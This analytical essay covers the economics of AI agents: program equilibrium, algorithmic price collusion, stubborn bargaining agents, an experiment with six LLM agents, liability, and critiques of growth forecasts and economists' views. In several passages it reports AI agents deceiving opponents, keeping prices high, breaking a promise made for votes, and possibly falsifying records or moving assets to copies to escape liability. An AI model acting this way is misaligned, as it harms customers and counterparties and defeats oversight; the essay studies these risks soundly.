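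The matching program is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy would make both sides defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" for this reason in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the other side's program to see what it does, and so treat two programs that behave alike the same way.

Two such programs could simulate each other for ever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the choice of the one after it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 0.95 points on average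 and the defector gets 1.2, far less than the 3 points the defector could have had by cooperating.

Reading code has often proved harder in practice. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament open to any program, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled.

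Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write programs to play repeated games, then read their opponents' programs and revise their own, for ten rounds. Agents told to deceive did little better than their opponents. When they simulated evolution among the agents, either cooperative or deceptive types could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a game of collecting coins on a grid, agents that maximised their own score displaced both. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and later relied more on how opponents had behaved, which is closer to ordinary reputation than to program equilibrium.

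These programs were short, but the AI models that write them consist of hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what a model will do. Glass therefore has each player submit a description of its strategy in plain English. An AI judge reads both descriptions and applies one player's strategy to decide whether that player shares a sum equally with the other or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, the best was to share with exactly those who would share with you. Always sharing came eighth and always keeping everything came last. Players gave up little by sharing in this game, since receiving a share was worth about five times what they lost by giving one. The descriptions were also accurate by design, because the judge carried them out as written, whereas a real agent could describe itself as a cooperator and then defect.

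### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation among sellers is bad for their customers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares program equilibrium to the price-matching promises that shops already make. If every shop promises to match any lower price, no shop can win customers by cutting its own, so all of them can charge what a monopolist would.

Algorithms may keep prices high even without a promise to do so. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues in which AI agents independently set prices above the competitive level in a repeated game. They also cite evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017.

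One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too soon. For example, two petrol stations might use algorithms to choose between a high and a low price, with the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both charge the high price, 1 each if both charge the low one, and 5 for a station that undercuts its rival. Each algorithm records what it has earned at each price. At first, both happen to try the low price together and earn 1, then both try the high price and earn 3. From then on they stay with the high price, so neither finds out that switching to the low price alone would earn it 5. Abada and Lambin, whom Hadfield and Koh cite, suggest that forcing algorithms to explore brings prices closer to the competitive level.

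A modeller therefore can't assume competitive prices just because there are many AI sellers. Hadfield and Koh add that a software company could sell every station an agent that is good at keeping prices high. The stations would then look like competitors but would in effect all rely on one agent.

### Bargaining agents that never yield

People who send an agent to bargain for them often want one that is less desperate for a deal than they are. They can only pick from the human agents available, but they may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences. Hadfield and Koh suggest modelling this as a two-stage game in which the owners first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain.

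Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, worries in Gulf Times that a company could train an AI agent never to give way in a negotiation. Few people refuse every compromise, he explains, partly because a bad reputation hurts them and partly because most lack the nerve, but an AI has no such inhibitions. For example, if a deal is worth $100 to the two sides together, a stubborn agent could insist on $90 of it.

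| | Other agent is flexible | Other agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| **Your agent is flexible** | $50 each | You $10, other side $90 |
| **Your agent is stubborn** | You $90, other side $10 | No deal |

If only one owner can afford a stubborn agent, that owner takes nearly everything, which is why Acemoglu expects more inequality in the near term. If everyone can afford one, the outcome may be worse. In the equilibrium where both owners use the same strategy and neither knows the other's choice, each picks a stubborn agent 80 per cent of the time. Talks then fail 64 per cent of the time, and each side gets $18 on average, compared with $50 each if both agents were flexible.

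Acemoglu would prefer AIs that advise people and leave the decision to them. A person could still follow ruthless advice, but would have the chance to reconsider. Competition also helps, because a seller with other customers can walk away from a stubborn buyer. Agents that read each other's code could agree to refuse anything except an even split, but Tennenholtz's theorem shows they could also settle on an uneven one. In the experiments that Hadfield and Koh cite, language models have so far bargained roughly as theory predicts, though some models get much better deals than others.

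### An economy of six agents

The experiments in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) come closer to a whole economy. They used 24 separate worlds, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay alive, plus 0.08 for each call to its model. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. Agents could send messages, vote and give one another energy, but nobody told them what social or economic strategy to follow. Each world ran for up to 25 days.

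The agents made 86 transfers in the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles. Thirty-four went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. In an extra world without puzzles, the agents sent 76 public messages but made no transfers.

The main experiment tested what happens when an elected leader controls access to work. In half of the 12 worlds, the leader assigned the puzzles, and in the other half, the software assigned them at random and the leader had no power. Letting the leader assign puzzles raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. But puzzles also went unassigned on about 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

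The software enforced votes and energy balances, but not promises. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the work to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". In four further worlds, where energy no longer affected survival, agents made 1 transfer, down from 41 in comparable worlds. They still traded votes for work, and they kept 9 of their 36 promises of access.

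These results suggest that a modeller should look first at who controls scarce resources and what happens to those who run out. Removing the instruction to survive, or replacing political words with neutral ones, made much less difference. But these agents learned language from human writing, which is full of loans and elections, so the study can't show that they would have invented either without having read about them. Their economy also couldn't support itself. In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units, about a quarter of what it cost to run them, and survived for 11 days on average.

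### How large a firm of AI agents can grow

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because buying services on the market involves transaction costs, such as the effort of finding a supplier. Managing work inside a firm also takes effort, which increases as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until handling one more task itself costs as much as buying it on the market.

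Suppose outsourcing any task has transaction costs of $50, and managing a firm's first task costs $1, its second $2, and so on. The firm then keeps 50 tasks in-house.

| What AI does | Cost of buying in a task | Cost of managing the nth task | Tasks in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 | $n | 50 |
| Halves the cost of buying in | $25 | $n | 25 |
| Halves both costs | $25 | $n ÷ 2 | 50 |
| Halves the cost of buying in and cuts the cost of managing by 90 per cent | $25 | $n ÷ 10 | 250 |

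We therefore can't tell from low coordination costs alone whether firms will grow or shrink. Hadfield and Koh see several reasons to expect growth. Human managers can pass on only some of what they know and have to watch for shirking, whereas AI agents can share information almost instantly and may have no tendency to shirk. Agents also produce data as they work, which a firm can use to improve all its copies at once. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few that span many industries. Such firms would not necessarily harm consumers, because a large firm can still face strong competition.

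Misalignment could limit this growth. If a firm's agents pursue goals of their own, or collude in ways that people can't detect, managing them will cost more than assumed in the last row of the table.

Firms also have to decide whether a person or an AI should check work last. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule from Zhong for tasks with a clear right answer. The firm divides each checker's chance of correcting an error by its chance of introducing one, and the checker with the higher ratio goes last. A person who corrects 60 per cent of errors and introduces errors into 5 per cent of correct work has a ratio of 12. An AI that corrects 80 per cent and introduces errors into 10 per cent has a ratio of 8, so the person should go last. If half the work starts out wrong, this order leaves errors in about 10 per cent of it, compared with 12 per cent if the AI goes last. But if the AI introduced errors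 into only 4 per cent of correct work, its ratio would be 20, and putting the person last would leave more errors than putting the AI last.

### Who pays when an agent breaks a contract

A supplier will hesitate to deal with an agent if it can't tell whom to sue. Companies have to register before they can sue or be sued. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no comparable registration system, and consider two ways to make someone answerable.

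One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Ordinarily, an employer is also liable only for what an agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. That limit is hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to make $1 million.

The other approach is to treat the AI as a legal person, as the law treats a corporation. It could then be sued in its own name, but this would achieve little unless it had assets that a court could seize. Suppose an agent with $10,000 can earn $1,000 from a contract that has a 5 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of damage. The expected damage is $5,000, but the agent can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is about $500. It would sign, although the contract does more harm than good. A registered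 owner with enough money to pay in full would refuse. Lawmakers could narrow this difference by requiring agents to hold more assets or carry insurance.

Property here would give an injured party something to collect, whereas in Salib and Goldstein's proposal it gives AIs a reason to keep the peace. The injured party could not collect, however, if the agent could move its money to a copy of itself before the trial.

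Contracts can also work without courts if agents know one another's records, because agents that cheat lose future business. But permanent records can be too harsh on an agent that broke a contract by accident, and agents may learn to falsify or erase their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which record tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players but not always among shorter-lived ones. An agent with a bad record could also start again as a fresh copy, so a blacklist would work only if the registry linked each copy to its original.

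## Checking a published forecast for hidden assumptions

Economists who forecast the effects of AI rarely state all their modelling choices. Readers can usually work out the unstated ones and test them in four steps.

1. Write down the conclusion, including its units, the period it covers and whom it concerns.
2. List what the model assumes about five things: whether AIs pursue goals of their own, whose spending counts as consumption, who owns the capital, how easily AIs can multiply, and who enforces property rights.
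3. Change each assumption in turn and work out the conclusion again.
4. Record which changes reverse the conclusion, and how large they have to be.

Some assumptions matter only in combination, so it is worth changing a few in pairs as well.

### Acemoglu's productivity estimate

In the first draft of a 2024 paper, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years. The unit is easy to misread, and Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out that this is the total for the decade, or about 0.07 per cent a year. The post described a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year as plausible, which would add up to 7.3 per cent over the decade.

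In the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the productivity gain from AI using a form of *Hulten's theorem*. The gain for the whole economy equals the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected 5 per cent of all work, measured by value, and made it 14 per cent cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7 per cent. Acemoglu took both inputs from existing studies. The published estimate is at most 0.66 per cent, or under 0.53 per cent after an allowance for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. In those tasks, the right decision depends heavily on context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from.

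Suppose the estimate would count as reversed if productivity rose by 10 per cent over the decade, or about one percentage point a year. Changing who owns the AI or whose spending counts as consumption does not affect the estimate, because the formula contains only tasks and costs. Cheap copying would raise it, but even if copies were free to run and eliminated the entire cost of the 5 per cent of work in the example, productivity would rise by only about 5 per cent.

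Agents that can learn new jobs would change the forecast much more, because they increase the fraction of tasks affected. If AI took on 40 per cent of all work and made it 30 per cent cheaper, the same multiplication would give 12 per cent. That figure is rough, since the theorem is accurate only for small changes, but it is 18 times Acemoglu's. His conclusion therefore depends mainly on the assumption that AI remains a tool with a limited range of uses.

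The estimate is therefore a reasonable account of how much the AI of the early 2020s could raise productivity, but a poor forecast for 2034. Studies available in 2024 could not measure the work of agents such as Luna, and Acemoglu's emphasis has since shifted.

### Trammell and Patel on inheritance

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) assume the opposite, that machines can produce every good and service or a close substitute. They conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save the most and invest for the long run.

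The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Each addition to capital was worth less than the last, like the bakery's extra ovens, so returns fell and wages rose. With robots that need no workers, this would no longer happen, and the robots' owners would receive a share of all income approaching 100 per cent.

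In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans already held 54 per cent of the public shares owned by households, while the poorer half held 1 per cent. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 19 per cent of American corporate capital when the essay appeared, up from 8 per cent in 2000. The *Gini coefficient* measures income inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same income, to 1, if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push it to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

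The essay includes AIs that invest and run companies, but treats them as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". To test this assumption, suppose a rich family starts with 1,000 units of wealth, an ordinary family starts with 100, and an AI that can own property starts with 10. All three earn 30 per cent a year, because Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5 per cent. The rich family reinvests 80 per cent of its income, the ordinary family half, and the AI all of it.

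| | Share of wealth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich family | 90% | 90% | 47% |
| Ordinary family | 9% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| AI | 1% | 10% | 53% |

The mechanism works as Trammell and Patel describe, and the most patient investor wins, but that investor is now an AI. At a return of 5 per cent, the AI would need about 480 years to overtake the rich family. A reader commenting on the essay argues that AIs will probably end up owning the capital anyway, because fast technological change creates new kinds of assets, people can't simply buy a share of everything, and AIs will know more about which assets to buy.

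If a shortage of land or minerals limits how many robots can be copied, the owners of those resources receive more of the income. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' present share of income at no more than about 5 per cent, but expect it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. That shift might benefit a different group of owners, but it wouldn't benefit workers. If some essential work still required people, the old correction would apply again and labour's share could even rise.

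Trammell and Patel discuss enforcement openly. They recommend a global, progressive tax on capital, because investors can escape a national one by building elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at a 100 per cent return.

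The tax also requires governments that still answer to ordinary people after their work has lost its value. Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some power because they could still cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. The same reader replies that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that such a threat would give the state a reason to want fewer people free. This reply seems right, and redistribution would then depend on institutions that people would have to secure before they lost their economic importance.

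### Catalini, Hui and Wu on checking AI's work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, describes an economy where AI agents can do almost anything cheaply. It concludes that growth in useful output will depend on how much of the agents' work people can check. It predicts that if firms deploy agents without checking them, measured output will soar while people get little from it.

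The cost of checking a task follows from a formula:

Cost of checking = expert's wage × time until mistakes come to light ÷ expert's experience

The waiting time matters because the expert remains responsible for the result until the truth is known. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5. If a software fault shows up within an hour, checking costs $20. If a faulty business strategy takes 2,000 hours to fail, checking costs $40,000. A firm willing to spend $1,000 on each check can have an agent do both jobs, but can afford to verify only the software.

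Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, and they lose that training when agents take over the work. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and recommends simulated practice to replace the lost training. If the next generation of experts had a score of only 2.5, both checks would cost twice as much. Experts who correct AI's mistakes also produce the data that developers use to automate more of their work, which the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse".

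Human judgement then limits growth in much the same way as land did in the robot economy:

Effective labour = (human steering and checking)^(1 − α) × (routine human work + verified agent work)^α

If α is 0.5 and routine human work is negligible, a hundredfold increase in verified agent work raises effective labour only tenfold.

The result depends on counting unverified work as worthless. Suppose agents do 100 units of work, people verify 20, and 90 per cent of the other 80 is what people wanted. In the model, the 20 verified units count as output and the 8 bad units drain resources. The remaining 72 appear in neither equation, although customers would presumably find them useful.

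Catalini, Hui and Wu could reply that nobody knows in advance which units are bad, and that a hidden flaw can do damage for years. In this example, using unverified work produces a net gain as long as each bad unit destroys less than nine times the value of a good one. Restaurants easily meet that condition, but software that controls a power grid might not. A forecast for the whole economy therefore needs evidence of how much damage hidden failures do, and the model includes none.

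The paper's conclusion also reverses if AIs can check one another reliably. Suppose 1,000 pieces of work contain 100 errors, and an AI checker misses 10 per cent of the errors, leaving 10. A second checker with unrelated weaknesses would leave only 1, but a copy of the first would miss the same 10. The paper assumes that AI checkers share the weaknesses of the agents they check, and represents this with a penalty "much greater than" 1, which it doesn't estimate. Shared weaknesses are a real danger among copies of one model, but less of a danger when different models are used together with automatic tests.

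Finally, the checks establish whether work serves people. AIs that owned capital and pursued their own goals would not need human approval, so their economy could grow without it. Checking would still limit how much of the output people could safely use.

### Which changes reverse which conclusions

| What changes | AI raises productivity by under 1 per cent in ten years | The richest savers and their heirs own nearly everything | Human checking limits growth |
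|---|---|---|---|
| AIs pursue goals and learn new work | Reverses if they take on a large part of all work | Reverses if they stop serving their owners | Reverses if they can check one another reliably |
| AIs' own spending counts as consumption | Holds | Holds while people own the AIs | Holds, but some "waste" becomes consumption |
| AIs own capital | Holds | Reverses: patient AIs replace the heirs | Reverses for total output, but not for what people can safely use |
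| Copying becomes easier or harder | Holds if free copies do only the same few tasks | Income shifts to landowners if land runs short, or to workers if robots still need them | Holds if copies share blind spots |
| Nobody enforces property rights or liability | Holds for tools, which can't seize anything | Reverses | Grows stronger, because firms have less reason to pay for checks |

Acemoglu's conclusion holds under most of the changes, but it isn't necessarily the most reliable of the three, because the one change that overturns it, agents that can learn new work, is the one AI developers are working hardest to bring about. It is therefore better to score a forecast by estimating the probability of each change that would reverse its conclusion than by counting the rows in which the conclusion holds.

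### Broadening the analysis or narrowing it openly

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit recommends two sound ways to deal with fragile assumptions, one of which is to broaden the analysis to include everything that might reverse the result. If a forecast relies on property rights, for example, the analyst has to study who will govern, which may lead to questions about violence and military technology. The answer is then a range of outcomes with probabilities. Kulveit considers this hard but necessary for anyone making forecasts or recommending policies.

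The other way is for the analyst to narrow the work openly by studying one mechanism, listing the assumptions, and explaining where the model does and doesn't apply. Trammell's robot economy is useful in this way because it shows how fast machines could multiply without predicting that they will.

Kulveit objects to narrow work that people present as broad. A model may be correct given its assumptions, but summaries and social media posts tend to omit them. Trammell and Patel say that they are exploring what follows from Piketty's model and make no claim about when AGI will arrive. But when announcing the essay, Patel wrote that full automation would "probably" leave descendants of today's most patient AI investors in control of all the galaxies. The essay also advises readers who want their heirs to own a share of the future to start accumulating capital early, which is good advice only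 if AIs don't end up with the capital.

Catalini, Hui and Wu offer strategies for individuals, companies, investors and governments, although their core model takes wages and checking budgets as given and they leave the full mathematics of their extensions to a later version. Some of this advice, such as keeping records of what agents do, would make sense under many assumptions. The advice to investors depends much more on human checking remaining scarce.

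### Whether ten assumptions leave almost nothing

Kulveit uses a simple calculation to show how quickly confidence should fall as assumptions accumulate. If an analysis relies on ten assumptions and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that the analysis needs all of them to hold.

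Assumptions about AI are often correlated. Suppose a forecast makes ten assumptions, and there is an even chance that AI remains a tool. If it does, each assumption has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and if it doesn't, each has a 30 per cent chance. Each then has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten are right is about 17 per cent, compared with about 0.6 per cent if they were independent.

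| Situation | Chance that the conclusion survives |
|---|---|
| Ten independent assumptions, all essential | 0.6% |
| Ten assumptions that depend on whether AI remains a tool, all essential | 17% |
| Ten independent assumptions, each with an even chance of reversing the conclusion if wrong | 11% |
| Ten independent assumptions, only three of them essential | 22% |

Kulveit's calculation covers only considerations that could reverse the result, so the list should exclude assumptions that make no difference. An analyst has to test the assumptions to know which those are, and the table of reversals shows that several of the five make no difference to Acemoglu's figure. The 60 per cent is also an illustration, not an estimate.

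Correlation between assumptions can also make a forecast less likely to be right. Kulveit gives the example of economists who assume both that comparative advantage will keep human work valuable and that firms can copy AIs as easily as they buy machines. Easy copying undermines the first assumption. If two assumptions each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that both are right is 36 per cent if they are independent, but only 20 per cent if they conflict as much as possible.

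In a comment, Kulveit gave a personal estimate that the central assumptions have about a one in 1,000 chance of holding for Acemoglu and one in 100 for Trammell. Trammell and Patel's conclusion about heirs depends mostly on the assumptions that AIs serve their owners, that AIs don't own capital themselves, and that the law protects human property. If these three were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 22 per cent chance of holding, given a one in 100 chance that all three do. They probably aren't independent, since AIs that reliably serve people would make the other two more likely. One in 100 is therefore a very pessimistic estimate, and a reader who accepts it should be able to say which of the three is so unlikely.

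### Conclusions that survive AI consumers

A reader of Kulveit's essay was disappointed not to find clear examples of models that fail once AIs become consumers or change people's preferences. It seemed to the reader that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for labour, did not depend on whether AIs do either.

The reader is largely right about those two forecasts. In the robot economy, growth depends on how much output goes into new robots, whoever owns them, and growth would be faster if AIs spent less than people do on other things. In Restrepo's model, labour's share falls regardless of who owns the compute. Changed preferences could halt that fall only by leading people to spend more on human carers and performers.

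Forecasts about how well people will live depend much more on assumptions about who owns the capital. Suppose output reaches 1,000 units and wages make up 10 per cent of it. If people own all the capital, they receive 100 in wages and 900 in profits. If AIs own 95 per cent of the capital, people receive the same 100 in wages but only 45 in profits. Human income falls from 1,000 to 145, although output and labour's share are the same in both cases. A correct forecast of growth and labour's share is therefore not enough to tell whether people will be rich.

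Claims about welfare also become unreliable if AIs can change what people want, as the companion that sold video games did. AIs could influence voters in the same way. Trammell and Patel's tax on capital requires a public that wants redistribution and keeps voting for it, so AIs that could persuade people to stop wanting it could keep the wealth without breaking any law.

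## Judging why many economists have resisted these concepts

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate depended on AI remaining a tool, and many other economists have made the same assumption without stating it. People who have noticed this have offered four explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| **Training:** economics courses create habits of thought that rule AGI out | Economists forecast small effects even when told to assume very capable AI, and people without the training forecast much larger ones |
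| **Journals:** editors and referees prefer small changes to known models | Economists take AGI more seriously in talks, books and private forecasts than in journals |
| **Weaker AI:** economists doubt that AI will become so capable | Economists give powerful AI a lower chance than AI experts do, but forecast similar effects once they assume it |
| **Caution:** economists remember technologies that fell short of the forecasts | Economists stay close to the historical record, can name what will slow AI down, and admit to great uncertainty |

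More than one of these explanations could be true. Training and caution are the hardest to tell apart, because both keep forecasts close to the past. But a cautious economist can still describe what would follow from AGI and give it some chance of happening, while someone whose training rules it out can't.

### Byrnes's diagnosis and the replies

In an August 2025 essay, Byrnes blames economists' training for their resistance, arguing that people who have seen films about robots ask sensible questions about AGI until they take economics courses.

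In replies to readers, Byrnes attributed this resistance to a conflict between two beliefs. One is that certain things, such as explosive growth, don't happen in real economies, and the other is that AGI is possible. Byrnes thinks many economists hold the first belief so firmly that they conclude AGI is impossible, when they should conclude from the possibility of AGI that such things can happen. In Byrnes's view, when someone mentions AGI, these economists either dismiss it as nonsense or charitably assume the speaker means something much weaker.

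Byrnes objects when economists assume that AGI won't arrive but don't say so. He doesn't object to those who say that AGI would have extreme consequences but that they don't expect it. Acemoglu, for example, based his estimate on the unstated assumption that nothing far beyond today's language models would arrive within ten years, even though those models had not existed ten years earlier.

One reader answered that economists, like academics in nearly every field, mostly just doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, and that their suspicion of grandiose claims is usually healthy. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists, neuroscientists and even AI developers make the same mistake, and that economists are no more to blame. Each profession tends to see AGI as more of what it already works with. Economists see automation, military people see a weapon, and language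 model researchers see a better language model.

That concession weakens the diagnosis, because if neuroscientists who never took an economics course have the same blind spot, economics courses can't be its main cause, although each field's training might produce its own version. Another reader objected that Byrnes had not shown that studying economics caused the problem at all. A fair test would compare students' views of AGI before and after an economics degree, but the essay doesn't make that comparison.

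Byrnes did not accept that the disagreement is about the next decade. People plan for the climate of 2050 and even 2100, Byrnes argued, so anyone who truly expected superintelligence within 50 years would already treat it as central to their view of the future. This is a good reply to economists who say only that AGI is far away, but it doesn't answer those who think AGI may never come.

Some economists in the discussion agreed with Byrnes. One wrote that intelligent colleagues understand the possible consequences of AGI less well than people picked roughly at random. Growiec wrote that economists typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool under human control. But these economists were commenting on a forum about AI risk, so they are a poor sample of the profession.

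### One economist's experience with journals

Growiec has also described trying to publish *The Economics of p(doom)*, his paper with Prettner on growth and the risk that AI causes human extinction. Audiences at several conferences and seminars received it well, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. One rejection came from *Futures*, a journal devoted to the study of the future, whose editors said the topic was outside its scope.

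An eighth attempt did reach two referees, who recommended rejection. Both said the paper lacked factual support, and one objected in particular to its subjective probabilities. That referee also found the definitions of alignment and *corrigibility* (an AI's readiness to let people correct it) too abstract because the paper gave no practical way to achieve either. The same referee thought the assumption that people could never reverse an AI takeover was "overly absolute".

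Growiec answers that nobody can measure the probability of extinction from past cases, and that the paper's main argument doesn't need an exact figure because, in most circumstances, even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more on prevention. Growiec attributes the journals' reaction partly to their preference for data. AI changes so fast that researchers end up studying systems that people have stopped using. Growiec also suspects that the subject frightens editors, which is harder to check.

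The explanation about journals predicts this contrast between friendly seminars and unfriendly journals. But the evidence is one author's account of one rejected paper, and good journals reject most of what they receive. *Futures* is interdisciplinary, so its decision is not evidence about economists. The paper is also about extinction, and an editor who turned it down might welcome a model of AI agents that trade or own capital. Growiec says modest extensions of established models are much easier to publish, and credits Charles Jones with getting a warning about existential risk into a leading economics journal. Another academic reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections.

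A psychologist who had spent four years in an economics department claimed that economists usually reject anything that challenges their core assumptions. A critic pointed out that behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from textbook rationality, challenged those assumptions and became an established field. Economics can evidently accept new assumptions, but that example doesn't show how quickly.

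Whatever their effect on publications, journals have no say in what an economist writes on a confidential questionnaire.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour.

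Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey completed it. The 69 economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. Only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and firms can delegate projects to it. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can wash the dishes and fix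 the plumbing in any home in the world. All three scenarios require AI to do these things as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but they don't require it to be widely adopted.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, the moderate one 47 per cent and the slow one 39 per cent. In the table, the chances are averages for each group, and the growth and participation figures are medians. *Labour force participation* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62 per cent when the survey ended.

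| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth in the late 2040s, all things considered | Yearly growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The second column shows that economists gave substantial progress almost the same chance as the AI experts did. This is evidence against the idea that economists simply expect weaker AI.

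The third column is less informative than it looks because it reports medians. Suppose an economist is certain that growth would reach 30 per cent in the rapid scenario and gives that scenario a 14 per cent chance. Her median forecast would still be close to 2.5 per cent, because the median falls within the other 86 per cent of possibilities. The fourth column shows the growth respondents expect if AI becomes very capable. The median economist expects 3.5 per cent, which is well above the recent trend but below US growth in the decades after the Second World War.

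Economists gave the lowest growth forecast of the four groups for the rapid scenario, which fits the explanation about training, but the gap is small. Without the adjustment for who took part, the economists' median rises to 4 per cent, the same as the superforecasters'. If economics courses kept people from forecasting explosive growth, the public should have forecast it, but they expected growth of 4.5 per cent and a smaller fall in participation than the economists did. Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3 per cent is about a tenth of the growth rate in the robot economy with an A of 2.

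Something other than economics training must be keeping all four groups' answers close to the historical record. One possible cause is the questionnaire. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that it displayed past data prominently, which may have anchored people's answers.

### Whether the caution is justified

Many economists explained their forecasts by citing the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. Others mentioned trade wars and ageing populations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some argued that power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

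Past experience partly supports the economists who have resisted these concepts. Even Kulveit, who thinks AGI will be different, grants that economists did well to expect little structural change from earlier technologies, such as those that gave everyone free knowledge and instant communication. The economists in the survey also did not dismiss AI. Their forecast of 2.5 per cent growth for the late 2020s was higher than eight of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions.

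The economists were also very unsure about the rapid scenario. The typical economist saw an 80 per cent chance that annual growth in the late 2040s would fall between 1 and 7 per cent. In their pooled answers, labour force participation had about a one in seven chance of dropping below 45 per cent by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Economists who could not conceive of AGI would not have given answers like that.

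Their reasons fit some parts of the rapid scenario better than others. Electrification was slow partly because managers had to learn to redesign their factories around it. In the rapid scenario, AI could do much of that redesign. Construction, permits and public resistance would still slow adoption, so a forecast of little change by 2030 is easy to defend. But a forecast for the late 2040s allows about 15 years for the building work, so an economist who still expects 3.5 per cent growth by then needs to identify a bottleneck that would last that long.

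### How much of the disagreement is about capability

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, argued in 2025 that disagreements about AI's economic effects are mostly about how capable AI will become, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, into parts. The figures below are for growth from 2025 to the start of 2030.

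| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | About 84% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

If we set aside individual uncertainty, about 98 per cent of the disagreement is about AI's effects and 2 per cent is about its capability. For participation in 2050, the ratio is even higher: disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7 per cent of total variance and disagreement about capability for 0.2 per cent.

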